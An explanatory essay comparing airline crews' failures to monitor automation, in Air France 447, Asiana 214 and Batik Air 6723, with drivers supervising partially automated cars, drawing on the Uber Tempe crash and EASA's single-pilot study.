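### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

The pilots of Air France 447 had not been inattentive for long periods before they had to take over from the autopilot. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. A few minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two first officers at the controls, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and the autopilot switched itself off. This timeline comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator.

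| Seconds after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying takes control by hand and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 65 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet |
| About 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
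| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Recovering requires lowering the nose, but the pilot flying mostly kept pulling it up.

The crew's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known pitch and thrust that keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading, but neither pilot recognised the situation clearly enough to call for it. They had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and the displays were confusing. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and some of its cues would have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose.

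The stall warning was also misleading. The system rejected its measurements when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped during the worst part of the stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem.

The monitoring partly worked. Within half a minute, the second pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to go back down. But he could not easily see or feel how his colleague was moving the controls, because the A330's two sidesticks are not linked. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but by the time they were correct again, the crew had a different emergency that nobody aboard had identified.

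### Asiana 214: the autothrottle that was not holding the speed

In clear weather on 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana 214 misunderstood what their automation was doing. Their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected a mode that changes altitude by adjusting thrust. He had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the automation began a climb.

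The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. He believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft at its target of 137 knots, but the speed dropped by more than 30 knots, and the 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

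The crew had several safeguards. The mode label changed to HOLD, but they either missed it or did not understand it, much like the pilots in the simulator study six years earlier. An instructor captain was monitoring, and a third pilot sat behind the two at the controls. The airline's rules also required the crew to abandon an approach that was not stable at 500 feet.

In its 2014 report, the NTSB concluded that the crew probably failed to monitor airspeed because of expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy likely contributed to both the instructor's failure and the pilot's. If both believed the autothrottle was controlling speed, neither had a strong reason to keep checking it. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, which was very late for an aircraft with its engines at idle.

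Alerts have failed crews in other accidents too. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 airline accidents from 1998 to 2014 and found that in the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert did not help the crew enough. The review has the same bias as the NTSB's, because a flight on which an alert works seldom ends in an accident.

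### Batik Air 6723: both pilots asleep

On 25 January 2024, a Batik Air A320 was flying from Kendari to Jakarta with 153 passengers. According to the preliminary report of the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the first officer had told the captain before the day's first flight that he had not rested properly. He had one-month-old twins at home. He slept for about half an hour during the earlier flight to Kendari.

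On the return flight, the captain asked to rest and fell asleep, leaving the first officer in control. The first officer later fell asleep too. Controllers called the aircraft but got no answer. The captain woke about 28 minutes after the first officer's last recorded radio call, found the aircraft off course and woke the first officer. They landed safely.

One pilot was supposed to stay awake while the other slept. This safeguard failed because the pilot on watch was also short of sleep, and nobody else was in the cockpit to notice when he fell asleep. The crew had taken off their headsets and turned up the loudspeaker, but the controllers' calls did not wake them. The KNKT also found that the airline lacked detailed procedures for pilots to assess their own fitness to fly and for regular checks on the cockpit during the flight.

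A prompt like Boeing's, set to 30 minutes or more, would not have woken these pilots before the captain woke on his own. Having a cabin crew member call the cockpit every 20 minutes might work better, because a pilot would have to answer a question instead of just pressing a switch.

The incident also bears on proposals to let one pilot monitor the aircraft alone in cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that airlines cannot show, with current cockpits, that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Its concerns included a lone pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated, and having no colleague to catch mistakes. However, nobody was monitoring Batik Air 6723 for up to 28 minutes, even though two qualified pilots were in their seats.

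## Which lessons from the cockpit apply to the car?

Airline crews have more time, training and help than drivers, and they still lose track of what their automation is doing. Casner, Hutchins and Norman warned in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016) that drivers would do worse, because partial automation gives people a false sense of security.

Norman (2016) compares pilots with drivers in an online note. Pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, but at cruising height they usually have that long. Drivers have far less training and may have only a fraction of a second. Norman says a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice and understand a problem, during which a car at 60 mph (97 km/h) travels about 270 metres. He gives no source for the ten-second figure. Drivers in takeover experiments took 2.72 seconds on average to act, though people can act before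 they understand the problem.

The 2016 paper also wrongly cited the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as an example of a crew fighting its automation. John Lauber, a former NTSB board member who later worked for Airbus, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Norman and his colleagues accepted the correction. Their argument does not need the example, because it depends on how much time and training people have.

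### Seconds in the car, minutes in the air

Suppose a driver at 70 mph (113 km/h) first sees a stopped car from 150 metres away:

150 m / 31.3 m/s = 4.8 seconds

Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes up the last 70 metres. That leaves 80 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to see the car, realise it is not moving and press the brake. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds would hit it at about 19 mph (30 km/h), and one who takes four seconds at about 56 mph (90 km/h).

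Now suppose an aircraft is falling from 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute:

35,000 ft / 10,000 ft per minute = 3.5 minutes

The crew has 44 times as much time as the driver, but they can't use all of it because pulling out of a descent takes height. If levelling off needs the last 10,000 feet, they have two and a half minutes to work out the problem.

Near the runway, pilots have only seconds too.

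| Situation | Time to impact or touchdown |
|---|---|
| Car at 70 mph, stopped car first seen at 150 m | 4.8 s |
| Asiana 214, after the low-speed alert, with the engines at idle | 11 s |
| San Antonio crash, after the Honda came into view | 12 s |
| Airliner 200 feet above the runway on a normal approach | About 16 s |
| Airliner falling from 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute | 210 s |
| Air France 447, after the autopilot switched off | 263 s |

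Air France 447 shows that even four minutes may not be enough to recover if nobody understands what is happening. Airlines have stricter procedures near the ground, where pilots have much less time to react. A driver supervising a car on a motorway has about as little to do as a pilot in cruise, but has to react about as fast as a pilot close to the runway.

### Other differences between the two jobs

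| | Airline crew | Driver supervising a car |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually minutes in cruise, seconds near the runway | Seconds |
| Training | A course on the aircraft type, then regular checks | Usually one driving test, perhaps decades ago |
| Number of people | At least two, with set roles | One, perhaps with an untrained passenger |
| Outside help | Controllers, and airline staff on the ground | Almost none |
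| Density of hazards | Other aircraft usually miles away, or 1,000 feet above or below | Other vehicles a few metres away |
| Failure signals | An alarm when the autopilot disconnects, but easily missed mode changes | Often none when the car has not detected a hazard |
| Option of stopping | None in flight, though the crew can climb away, circle or divert | A few seconds of braking, with a risk of being hit from behind |

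Nearly all of these differences make the driver's job harder. For example, air traffic controllers usually keep airliners cruising at the same height at least five nautical miles (9 km) apart. A driver at 70 mph with a two-second gap is 63 metres behind the car ahead.

The car's main advantage over an aircraft is that it can stop. This makes an automatic fallback much simpler to build for a car than for an aircraft, which has to find a runway and land.

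### Did training make flying safe?

*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) argues that education could make drivers safer, as it had pilots. The paper notes that advanced autopilots spread to about half of the US airline fleet between 1983 and 1996 without lowering the crash rate. Crashes became rarer in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were teaching pilots about automation, teamwork and the limits of their own attention.

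Longer manuals were not enough for pilots. A Boeing 727 manual from 1970 had 342 pages, and a recent one for the Airbus A320 has about 2,700. Casner and Hutchins think carmakers are repeating aviation's mistake of the 1980s by adding pages to the owner's manual.

The timing is weak evidence that training caused the fall in crashes. Casner and Hutchins say regulations did not change during the period, but in 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to fit a better terrain-warning system by 2005. Other equipment and procedures were also improving. Training probably contributed, but a graph of yearly crashes cannot show how much.

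Their proposed syllabus for drivers is still sensible. It covers what each function does, what can block its sensors and how quickly attention fades. It would also have warned drivers about a situation much like the one in San Antonio, in which the car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle that the automation probably won't handle. In two studies they cite, even simple advice had a lasting effect on how drivers saw and used automation.

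They also concede that ordinary driver education has done little to reduce teenagers' crashes, and that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention does not have a good record.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a trained, paid supervisor can fail. Uber was testing a Volvo XC90 that it had modified to drive itself on mapped routes. Much like a Level 2 driver, the operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

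The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The training included a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, and trainees had to pass written and driving tests. She had since covered the test route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance reward.

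At 9:58 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake if braking would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator instead.

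The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car, travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h), hit and killed the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

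The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed.

The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, so teaching her more about how the automation worked would not have addressed the problem. One crash cannot show that training is useless, but it does show that an operator can know the job and still not do it.

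Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while companies such as GM's Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). The second person had mainly made notes on a laptop, so the role was not equivalent to that of the pilot monitoring in a cockpit. But the NTSB thought that having a second person gave the crew another chance to spot a hazard and reminded the driver of what the job was.

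Uber asked operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, which could hardly work once each operator was alone in the car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors' checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors seldom reviewed the cabin video, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited its test cars to 25 mph (40 km/h) and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

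### One pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar cut in crew, called "extended minimum-crew operations". One pilot would fly alone for long periods of cruise while the other slept, so airlines could use fewer pilots on long-haul flights. EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned the 2025 study of this idea.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The planned rest periods were 120 to 150 minutes, while controlled rest is limited to 45 minutes.

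Longer sleep makes it harder for one pilot to call on the other for help. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The A320 experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but it had few participants. Crews did report trouble working as a team again after an emergency cut the rest short. This may be partly because the experimenters had not given them a procedure for briefing the pilot who had just woken.

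Most pilots in the simulator also found it hard to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping. Several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes up to an emergency. A lone pilot might therefore get help quickly, but from someone not yet fit to give it.

EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot during cruise is as safe as having two. Its concerns included drowsiness, incapacitation, the loss of cross-checks, grogginess after sleep, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

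This does not prove that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well these would work.

The proposal is on hold. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further. The agency is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" equipment, including monitors for alertness and incapacitation, which would first have to be proven in flights with two pilots. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and so has an interest in protecting their jobs, said the idea had stalled for the time being.

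Regulators let an ordinary driver supervise a car at 80 mph but won't leave a trained pilot alone in cruise, because they are comparing each with a different alternative. The lone pilot would replace two pilots, while the supervising driver replaces one person driving by hand. The study is therefore not evidence against Level 2. Carmakers can still adopt EASA's order of events, in which a monitoring system must be shown to work before anyone removes the safeguard it is meant to replace.

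### What carmakers can copy

Cars could give drivers tasks at important moments, as airlines do by having pilots call out altitudes. For example, a car could ask the driver to confirm a lane change. Casner and Hutchins suggest having the car point out roads with many crashes or pedestrians and advise the driver to turn the automation off. Pilots often make their altitude calls late or skip them, so such tasks will catch only some lapses.

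Clear mode displays matter in both cars and aircraft. Casner and Hutchins found that cruise control in some cars has one minimum speed for switching on and a different one for staying on. Some functions can also switch themselves off with only subtle feedback. Pilots miss many mode changes even when the display highlights them, so carmakers should reduce the number of modes as well as improve the display.

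Practice is useful for drivers too, but in a more modest form than for pilots. Most drivers still steer by hand every day, so they are less likely than pilots to lose basic skills. But they lack experience of the automation failing, which they could get safely in a simulator. Drivers could also learn simple procedures, such as not using the automation when drowsy and keeping a foot near the brake. In one study that Casner and Hutchins cite, drivers moved their feet away from the pedal, sometimes underneath it.

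Incident reporting may work better in cars than in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from US pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Drivers are unlikely to write such reports, but a car can record late braking and ignored alerts automatically. If carmakers share the data and protect drivers' privacy, investigators could study thousands of near misses instead of waiting for a fatal crash.

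### What carmakers cannot copy

A car has no second pilot. Many drivers travel alone, and a passenger may notice danger but has no training, no duty to watch and usually no controls. Airlines also select their pilots, limit their working hours and can dismiss them, while carmakers sell to almost anyone with a licence.

Drivers also cannot take as long as pilots to recover. A Level 2 driver who looks up from a phone has no colleague to keep driving in the meantime, and slowing down gains only a little time.

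### Can software replace a colleague?

Casner and Hutchins suggest that researchers study what good co-pilots say and have the car imitate them, for example by pointing out a hard-to-see cyclist at night. That would give the driver much more information than a reminder to look ahead.

However, the car can mention only what it has detected, and drivers might start waiting for its comments. Pilots have made the same mistake with warning systems. In 1988, a US airline crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The warning system that should have caught the error was not working, and 14 people died.

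Researchers also disagree about the SAE levels. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, call the levels a liability for designing and regulating automated vehicles, and they too draw on aviation. A pilot switches individual systems on and off but remains responsible for the flight throughout. Drivers, however, need to know whether they may look away, and the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 at least makes that clear.
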